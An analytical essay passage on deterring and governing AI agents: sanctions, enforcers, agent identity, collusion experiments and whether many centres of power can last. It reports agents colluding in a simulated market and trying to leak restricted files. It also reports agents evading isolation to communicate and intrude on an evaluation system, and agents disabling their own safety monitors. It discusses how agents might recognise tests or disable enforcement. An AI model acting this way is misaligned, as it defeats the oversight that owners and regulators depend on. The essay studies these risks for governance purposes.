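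Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse 1% of honest agents, honest agents risk punishment too, and deterrence depends only on how much breaking the rule adds to that risk. The sanction then has to rise from 50 to about 53. A bigger problem is that if 100 out of 10,000 agents break the rule, the inspectors catch 20 of them and accuse 99 honest agents, who then pay more than 80% of the fines.

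Better detection would therefore do more good than larger fines. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for ICML 2026, similarly argues that societies of agents do not simply need more punishment, and calls for research on what makes sanctions understandable, legitimate, proportional and reversible.

### Whether penalties deter software

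The calculation assumes that an agent weighs costs against gains. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested this assumption on twelve language models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation in the prompt covered purchases above $1,000 and favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400. In one version the fine was also $2,400 and an audit was unlikely, so the expected penalty was well below the saving. In another the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely.

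When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. Adding the small fine cut its compliance to 34%, and the large fine restored it to 100%. Gemma 4's compliance fell from 100% to 48% with the small fine. These models seem to have treated the fine as a price, like the parents in a study who collected their children late more often after a day-care centre introduced a fine for it. But five of the twelve models complied every time even with the small fine. Each percentage comes from at most 25 trials, so the figures are uncertain.

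Other information could affect compliance more than the size of the fine. When the prompt described the rule neutrally and enforcement was weak, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. Telling it that another company had paid a fine raised this to 92%. Under the same weak enforcement, an employee's mention of an urgent deadline could reduce compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models.

In this experiment, the company would have paid the fines, and the assistant had nothing of its own to lose. Most penalties for AI agents will probably work this way. An owner who has to pay can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch to another model, so a fine may improve behaviour even if the agent ignores it. But this happens only after the owner notices, and only if the authorities can find the owner.

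### Tracing an agent to someone who can pay

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose several tools for this. Identity binding verifies who a person or company is and links them to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its registered keeper. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only for purposes such as legal action. An agent ID would identify one running copy of an agent, because copies of the same model can have different users and permissions. It could also carry certificates of the agent's properties, such as which tools it can use.

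They also want ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions. Each tool changes a different part of the deterrence calculation. Reports raise the chance of detection, a known owner raises the sanction someone can collect, and cancelling a fraudulent purchase removes the gain.

Tracing agents to their owners helps most when one owner has many agents. Suppose an owner runs 100 agents, each with a deposit of 20, and all of them break the rule for a total gain of 1,000. If each agent can lose only its own deposit, inspectors have to catch half of them to cancel the gain. If catching any one agent costs the owner all 2,000, a chance of about 0.7% of catching each agent is enough, provided the chances are independent. Inspectors will then catch at least one agent about half the time, which makes the owner's expected loss about 1,000.

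But an owner can be a shell company with almost no money, which brings back the problem of the small deposit. Larger deposits or compulsory insurance would help, though they would burden small owners most. Chan and colleagues add that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, while tools for undoing mistakes help even if few organisations adopt them.

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey published in April, found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk but does not settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its mandate. Ordinary contract and negligence law can still apply to owners, but a victim may struggle to prove whose agent caused the harm, especially if one agent delegated the work to another. No technical standard covers the whole chain of delegation. Standards for communication between agents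 are more developed, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that version 1.0 of Agent2Agent came out in March.

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that accountability for agents has to rest on identifiable people or organisations, supported by records of what each agent did and which model it used. In the blockchain system that Ruan and Zhang propose, agents stake money, and those that perform badly gradually lose reputation and work. The system's founders supply the registrar that ties each agent to a human, so everyone has to trust that office from the start, even though the design divides power. Ruan and Zhang leave the question of electing the registrar to future work.

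### Who pays the enforcer

If one fishing agent takes too much, the other four benefit when somebody punishes it, but the burden falls on whoever does it, so each would rather leave the punishing to another. Obeying the rules without helping to enforce them is called second-order free riding.

People often pay to punish cheats anyway, but AI agents may not respond the same way. In an experiment reported in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), people's final contributions to a common fund were about twelve tokens higher when they could punish each other. Language-model agents of every size tested contributed slightly less when they had that option.

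An alternative is to pay a common enforcer in advance. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compared the two methods in a mathematical model. Each member of a group of five can join a joint project or stay out and earn 1. Each contribution of 1 unit triples and goes to the other four in equal shares, so each member earns 2 if everyone contributes. Some members fine free riders themselves after the project (peer punishment). Others pay 0.7 beforehand into a fund that does the fining (pool punishment). Over time, members copy whoever earns more.

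Under peer punishment, nobody has to punish while everyone contributes, so members who are willing to punish look exactly like members who are not. The unwilling can multiply by chance until free riders can return safely. Under pool punishment, payments into the fund are visible even when there is nobody to fine, so the fund can also penalise members who do not pay. Pool punishment took over and remained very stable when it included this rule. Without the rule, peer punishment usually prevailed, but cooperation kept breaking down.

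Members give up some earnings for this stability, because each earns 1.3 under the fund instead of the 2 they could earn if everyone contributed and nobody needed punishing. Joining also has to be voluntary. When everyone in the model had to take part, free riders took over, because members could no longer withdraw from a failing project and start again. This condition may suit a trading platform that agents can decline to join, but it suits a fishery less well, because a boat that stays out of the agreement can still catch the fish.

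The fund is a small central authority, although its members could in principle hire and dismiss whoever runs it, as some villages do with their guards. Sigmund and colleagues leave open who would oversee the enforcers. The rule that makes the fund stable could also protect a corrupt fund, since members who stopped paying in protest would be fined like anyone else.

Members could contribute work instead of money. Törnberg suggests that owners of research agents should earn credits by reviewing other agents' papers and use them to submit their own. This spreads the work of checking, but some owners might supply careless reviews or approve each other's papers. To address this, Törnberg proposes having the reviews reviewed too and letting authors appeal to someone independent.

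### A market with fines

*Institutional AI* tested a common enforcer in a simulated market where two firms each made two products. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each taking over one product. The experiment replicates an earlier study in which each firm could make a different product more cheaply. With that study's figures, a firm earns about 1,444 a round if both compete and 1,800 if they divide the market.

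The experiment compared three regimes, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts prohibited collusion and market division and warned that they might be monitored. The third had a public graph of rules, which set out every penalty and every way back to good standing. A simple program with no language model monitored the firms' output and market shares. It responded to suspicious patterns with a warning, then with fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally with suspension. Firms could earn relief by competing again.

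| Regime | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written prohibition | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Public rules with penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

Under the written prohibition, severe collusion fell only from 45 runs to 40, which could easily be chance. GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the prohibition than without it. The penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations of models.

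Penalties that started low and rose worked partly by correcting firms after they had begun to collude, not only by deterring them. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. The low starting fines may be one reason it acted so often. Dividing the market gains a firm about 356 a round, and the lowest fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so that fine deters a firm only if it expects to pay at least 57% of the time. A fine of the whole profit needs only a 20% chance.

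The size of the improvement is harder to judge. The program checked for specialised firms and concentrated markets, and the researchers used the same two features to measure collusion. The notices also advised firms to diversify. Some firms may have learned to avoid the pattern that triggered fines without competing much harder. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines may account for part of that.

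### A written rule that worked

In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), a study from the POLIS research programme, a written rule did as well as the best enforcement. An agent had a restricted file and a task that needed a specialist. It could use a specialist in its own organisation or a more valuable one at another organisation. Sending the file outside required approval or an authorised way of removing the sensitive content. The study ran 384 episodes under each of six arrangements. In two of these, software checked each action and could block it.

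| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 86.5% |
| Brief written rule | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 93.5% |
| Software check of the file's current status | 22 | 93.2% |
| Software check of the file's history | 0 | 95.6% |

No violations occurred under the detailed rule or the check of the file's history. The agents never tried to send the file improperly under the detailed rule, whereas they tried in 51 episodes under the history check and the software blocked them every time. In 44 of those episodes, the agent then found a permitted way to finish the task. The weaker check failed only where a file's current status no longer matched its original restriction, and one model, DeepSeek V3.2, accounted for 18 of its 22 failures. How well enforcement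 software works therefore depends on which record it checks. Zero violations in 384 episodes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

Much of the difference between the two experiments is probably due to how much agents stood to gain by breaking the rules. In POLIS, the forbidden route was worth 10 and the same route with approval was worth 9, so an agent gained only 1 by breaking the rule. In the other experiment, dividing the market raised a firm's profit by about a quarter, and no permitted alternative was nearly as profitable.

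The POLIS rule was also easier to follow than the written prohibition on market division. One agent decided whether to send the file, and the detailed rule listed the main shortcuts that remained forbidden and the allowed alternatives. Market division develops over many rounds from the choices of two firms. A firm maximising its profit has a legitimate reason to make more of whatever it makes cheaply, and the prohibition did not specify how much specialisation was too much.

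Neither study shows whether written rules or software are better in general. The arrangements in POLIS differed in what information agents received as well as in enforcement, as Abdullah X acknowledges, and the market regime combined fines with advice and public notices. Written rules and software can also support each other. In another POLIS experiment, four agents shared computing time under a cap of 30 units each. When agents instructed to serve the whole group were told the cap, those that needed less than 30 units asked for exactly 30 in 16 of 256 decisions, compared with 2 when the cap was hidden. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced this to zero.

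A world with many owners cannot rely on written instructions alone because, as Ruan and Zhang point out, nobody can write the prompt of another owner's agent. To protect itself from other companies' agents, a company needs a check at a boundary those agents must cross.

### Weak enforcers and strong agents

The agents at that boundary may eventually be far more capable than whoever checks them. Krier's small checking tasks and restricted messages are meant for this case. A harbourmaster with a scale can tell whether a boat is carrying more than 10 tonnes of fish, even if the captain knows far more about fishing.

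Krier adds that designers can make any task a test and any colleague a copy of the agent itself, an advantage that police do not have over people. If a tenth of all tasks are tests in which the designers always detect cheating, and the agent cannot tell which they are, the chance of detection is at least 10% even if inspectors miss every real violation. A sanction of 100 is then enough to deter a gain of 10. Krier also notes that competition authorities excuse a cartel member who reports the others. Rewarding agents for reporting collusion in a similar way could make it risky for an agent to propose it to its checker.

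All this depends on the agent being unable to recognise the tests, find another channel or interfere with the checker. According to Törnberg, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI's internal security tests found an unauthorised way to communicate in July 2026. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face to learn about the evaluation system. In October, OpenAI reported that two agents had disabled or weakened their own safety monitoring during coding work. It had not determined whether they were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026).

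Engineers can put monitors beyond an agent's permissions, but they have to find every route the agent could use to reach those monitors, and a more capable agent may find one they missed. Checking work is also not always easier than producing it. Weighing a fishing catch is simple, but a subtle flaw in a long program may be harder to find than it was to insert.

If an agent has a chance *q* of disabling enforcement before it takes effect, the condition for deterrence becomes *p* × (1 − *q*) × *s* ≥ *g*. With a gain *g* of 10 and a 20% chance of detection *p*, the sanction *s* has to rise from 50 to 100 if *q* is 50%, and to 500 if *q* is 90%, while no sanction is large enough if the agent is certain to disable enforcement.

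Fines are of little use against an agent that could seize control or cause irreversible harm, because afterward nobody may be able to collect them. Enforcers would have to prevent such actions, for example by controlling access to dangerous materials or large amounts of computing power. A weak enforcer can do this as long as it controls something the strong agent needs and cannot get elsewhere.

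## Whether many centres of power would last

A weak enforcer can restrain a strong agent only while it controls something the agent needs. If one company or government became so powerful that it needed nothing from the others, plural rule would end, however good the rules had been. Bostrom expected a single power to emerge eventually because human societies have kept growing larger. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave an economic reason to expect a similar outcome.

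### How protection agencies merge

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines people without a state who pay private agencies to protect them. Eventually, clients of two agencies have a dispute, and the agencies disagree about who is right. If they fight and one of them always wins, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each wins near its own headquarters, people move or switch agencies until each agency has its own territory. If they are evenly matched, they tire of fighting and agree to obey a common court. In every case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system for judging disputes and enforcing rights.

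Most markets do not end this way, because a product such as a car stays useful even when someone else has a better one. But second-best protection is worth little against an opponent who has the best. Each client who joins the strongest agency makes the other agencies' protection less valuable, so more clients leave them.

Some people may still refuse to join. As the Fraser Institute's *The Minimal State* (2023) explains, Nozick thinks the dominant agency is justified in stopping them from enforcing their own rights against its clients, because that puts others at risk. It must compensate them, which it can do by protecting them from its clients. The agency then covers everyone and has become a minimal state, although nobody planned one.

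Nozick's argument does not by itself show that one power will rule the world. He expects either one minimal state or several in different places, and the agencies that share a court still exist separately. If the court has no force of its own, the result looks much like Vincent Ostrom's polycentric order. In Nozick's story, the territories stay separate because an agency gets weaker far from home. Distance may protect AI centres less, because software can work anywhere with a connection, though data centres and chip factories are still on somebody's land.

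### Peacekeeping or a cartel

Protection agencies that have learned to cooperate might also collude against their clients. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1992 that protection is a network industry, in which a firm is useful only if it cooperates with the others, and that this makes collusion especially easy. Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, reply that he overlooks the difference between cooperation that enforces itself and cooperation that doesn't. Agencies have a reason to keep accepting arbitration because they would otherwise have to fight, but members of a price cartel have a reason to cheat because they can win clients by charging less.

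Cowen and Sutter accept that a cartel takes more cooperation than arbitration does. But they point out that agencies organised well enough to arbitrate with each other can refuse to arbitrate with newcomers. Few people would join a newcomer if all its disputes ended in violence. Large AI platforms that accept each other's identity certificates could similarly reject a new platform's.

*Law as a Regulated Private Good* (Hanson 2000) proposes antitrust regulation of private law because agencies might collude. That might keep the agencies separate, but the regulator would have to be strong enough to break up a cartel of the strongest agencies, so it would itself be a centre of power, though a limited one.

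### Whether a lead in AI research compounds

The company with the best AI can pull ahead in a way Nozick's agencies could not, by using its AI for AI research. Its AI may then improve faster than its rivals' AI. Whether its lead grows depends on how much a more capable AI speeds up research and how much rivals can copy.

Suppose a leader starts with an ability of 120 and a follower with 100. The table shows the leader's ability divided by the follower's. Where growth speeds up, the growth rate is proportional to ability, so an ability of 100 grows by 100% a year and an ability of 200 by 200%.

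| Year | Each adds 100 a year | Each doubles every year | Growth speeds up with ability | Growth speeds up, and copying halves the gap each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 2.43 | 1.10 |

Faster research is therefore not enough to produce a runaway lead. If the leader and the follower both double every year, the ratio of leader to follower stays the same. Even when growth speeds up, the follower can cancel the leader's advantage by copying enough. But if the follower could close only a quarter of the gap each year, the ratio would rise to about 1.39 by the third year.

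Followers can copy the leader by reading papers, hiring its staff, training on its model's answers or stealing the model. The leader can try to prevent most of this. It may also have an advantage that others cannot copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A better model would then attract more users, who would provide more feedback.

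### The gap in 2026

The easiest gap to measure is between closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each open model lags by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

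These gaps do not show a lead that compounds. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released in November 2026. Other major open models were further behind, by up to about six months. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The difference was much larger in the Llama 2 era. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis gives Llama 2 a combined score of about 40 on the tests of that time, against 76 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

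The true gap may be wider than these figures suggest. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the leading laboratories do hold stronger models than they have released. Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, possibly because developers tune their models to questions they can see.

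The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail the best closed models by about 4.4 months, and that the length of task the closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lag would make their tasks about 21 times as long. So far, open models seem to be catching up, since Mozilla estimates that their task length doubles every 3.9 months.

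### Many agents, few owners

A million copies of a model run by one company are one centre of power, because one decision can change or stop them all. If a thousand companies each download the model and run their own copy, control is divided among a thousand owners, and the developer cannot take the model back. The companies' agents may still share the same blind spots.

But they need hardware to run it on. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model, which fill more than a terabyte of memory at one byte each. Few organisations own suitable machines, so most would rent them from a cloud company that could cut them off. There is even less choice further up the supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. The supply chain is extremely concentrated, but different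 countries control different steps, so each can obstruct the others.

The supply of open models also depends on a few developers, who could stop publishing them, and on governments, which could forbid publication. In Mozilla's ranking from 1 September, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla also reports that Washington had recently debated banning open models and decided against it.

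Control over the main agent protocols is more widely shared. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol and Google created Agent2Agent, and both companies handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation. Anyone who dislikes a change can keep the old version or write a new one. But a protocol is useful only if others use it too, so the largest platforms have more influence than their formal votes give them. A company that controlled the main register of agents, or the payments between them, could exclude competitors even if every protocol stayed open.

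### Coalitions and the cost of conquest

If one centre becomes dangerous, the others can combine against it. Suppose the strongest holds 40% of all power and four others hold 15% each. Together the four outweigh it by 60 to 40. If one of them stays neutral, the other three still win by 45 to 40, but if that one joins the leader, they lose by 55 to 45. The leader therefore has to win over only one of the four, and it can do so by offering a share of what the other three have.

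Rival states have sometimes stopped one power from dominating them and sometimes failed. European coalitions eventually defeated Napoleon, but the Chinese state of Qin conquered its six main rivals by 221 BC, partly by breaking up their alliances. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), by Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, examined eight international systems spanning more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance.

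Conquest is also expensive. In *Law as a Private Good*, the economist David Friedman argues that the expense of warfare would lead rival protection agencies to negotiate rather than fight. Nuclear weapons make conquest even less attractive for states. AI could make conquest easier if a leading power could disable its rivals' computers without a war. But, as Drexler warned, rivals who expected this might strike first.

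A leading power may not need to conquer the others if it could sell them AI services so good that they come to depend on it. Governments form military alliances against invaders more readily than against suppliers. Nozick similarly doubts that boycotting the clients of an outlaw protection agency would work, because the clients may be able to hide their membership or may value the agency's extra protection more than the dealings they lose.

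### When institutions no longer need people

Even a lasting balance of power might not protect people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace people in these roles, institutions lose a reason to serve them. This could happen gradually, without a coup or a power-seeking AI system. The changes may also reinforce each other, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law.

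This is a particular problem for the polycentric view, which relies on people's freedom to take their work, money or support elsewhere. Suppose a city raises 80 of its 100 units of revenue by taxing residents' work. If a tenth of the residents leave because the city treats them badly, it loses 8 units. If AI businesses later supply 95 units and taxes on residents' work supply the other 5, the city loses 0.5 from the same departure. Having ten cities to choose from would not help much, because all ten would rather attract AI businesses, perhaps by giving them the land and electricity that residents use. The centres could keep each other in check indefinitely without any of them serving people.

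One reply is that people can have power without being useful. Pensioners in many democracies live fairly well because they vote and own property. If everyone owned a share of the AI economy, governments and companies would still have reason to please them. Loyal AI delegates could also help people watch officials and challenge decisions, which few have time to do now.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that ownership and voting rights may not survive once people lose the power that backs them. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, for example, but automated weapons might not. States that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, since many are not very accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests securing these rights before people's labour loses its value.

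A singleton would not face competitors that gained by neglecting people, but it would not need people either.

### Shared authority over code-breaking

A current case shows how several centres can share a dangerous discovery. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it about what to publish and when, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal offices had announced that there was no immediate, widespread threat.

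The companies' statement did not mention a pause, but *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked laboratories to pause this work and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused at the NSA's request (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post). They said the agency is considering further rules, including security clearances for sensitive research and a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

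No single party controlled everything in this case. The companies had the models and the findings, and the government had influence over disclosure and apparently over further research. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies publicly backed a faster move to new encryption. Defenders of plural institutions hope for this kind of cooperation, which did not require a singleton.

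It is a poor example of cooperation under public rules, though. VandeHei compares the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime, and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Outsiders cannot easily find out who made a decision, or appeal against it. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, and seeing new weaknesses first could help it do both. The companies could also capture the agency, since it relies on them to report what they find.

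The privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that telling laboratories to stop would be unwise and ineffective. He wants the civilian standards agency NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government is right to decide how companies carry out such sensitive work.

How long a pause can help depends on how quickly other developers catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, and many organisations may take longer. If developers elsewhere are only a few months behind, they could find the same weaknesses before everyone has switched. Having many capable developers prevents one company from dominating, but it also makes it harder for a few cautious companies to contain a dangerous discovery.

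### Signs that plurality is holding or failing

The number of AI companies is a poor measure of plurality, because many of them could depend on one supplier. What happens when centres of power compete or disagree, or when one of them disappears, would be better evidence.

| What to observe | Sign that plurality is holding | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in ability, including unreleased models | Followers keep pace or catch up | The ratio grows, even if the lag in months does not |
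| Owners who leave a platform | They keep their customers and reputation | They lose most of their business |
| A leader that breaks a shared rule | Others make it stop and repair the harm | Others make separate deals with it |
| Decisions that hurt people but help AI businesses | Voters or customers can reverse them | Institutions ignore the objections at no cost to themselves |

A few calm years would be weak evidence that many centres of power will last. In the example of compounding research, the leader's advantage rises only from 1.20 to 1.32 in the first year, which measurement error could hide. Scores for released models might miss the change, so laboratories could report the scores of their unreleased models to an independent body, which would publish the size of the gap without revealing the laboratories' methods.

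Governments and companies could also rehearse losing a major supplier. For a day, a sample of hospitals, banks and public offices would do without one company's models and computing services, with human staff ready to step in. If they could switch to other suppliers and keep working, no single supplier would have a veto over them. If most had to stop, that company would already have much of the power of a central authority, even if it had never used it.
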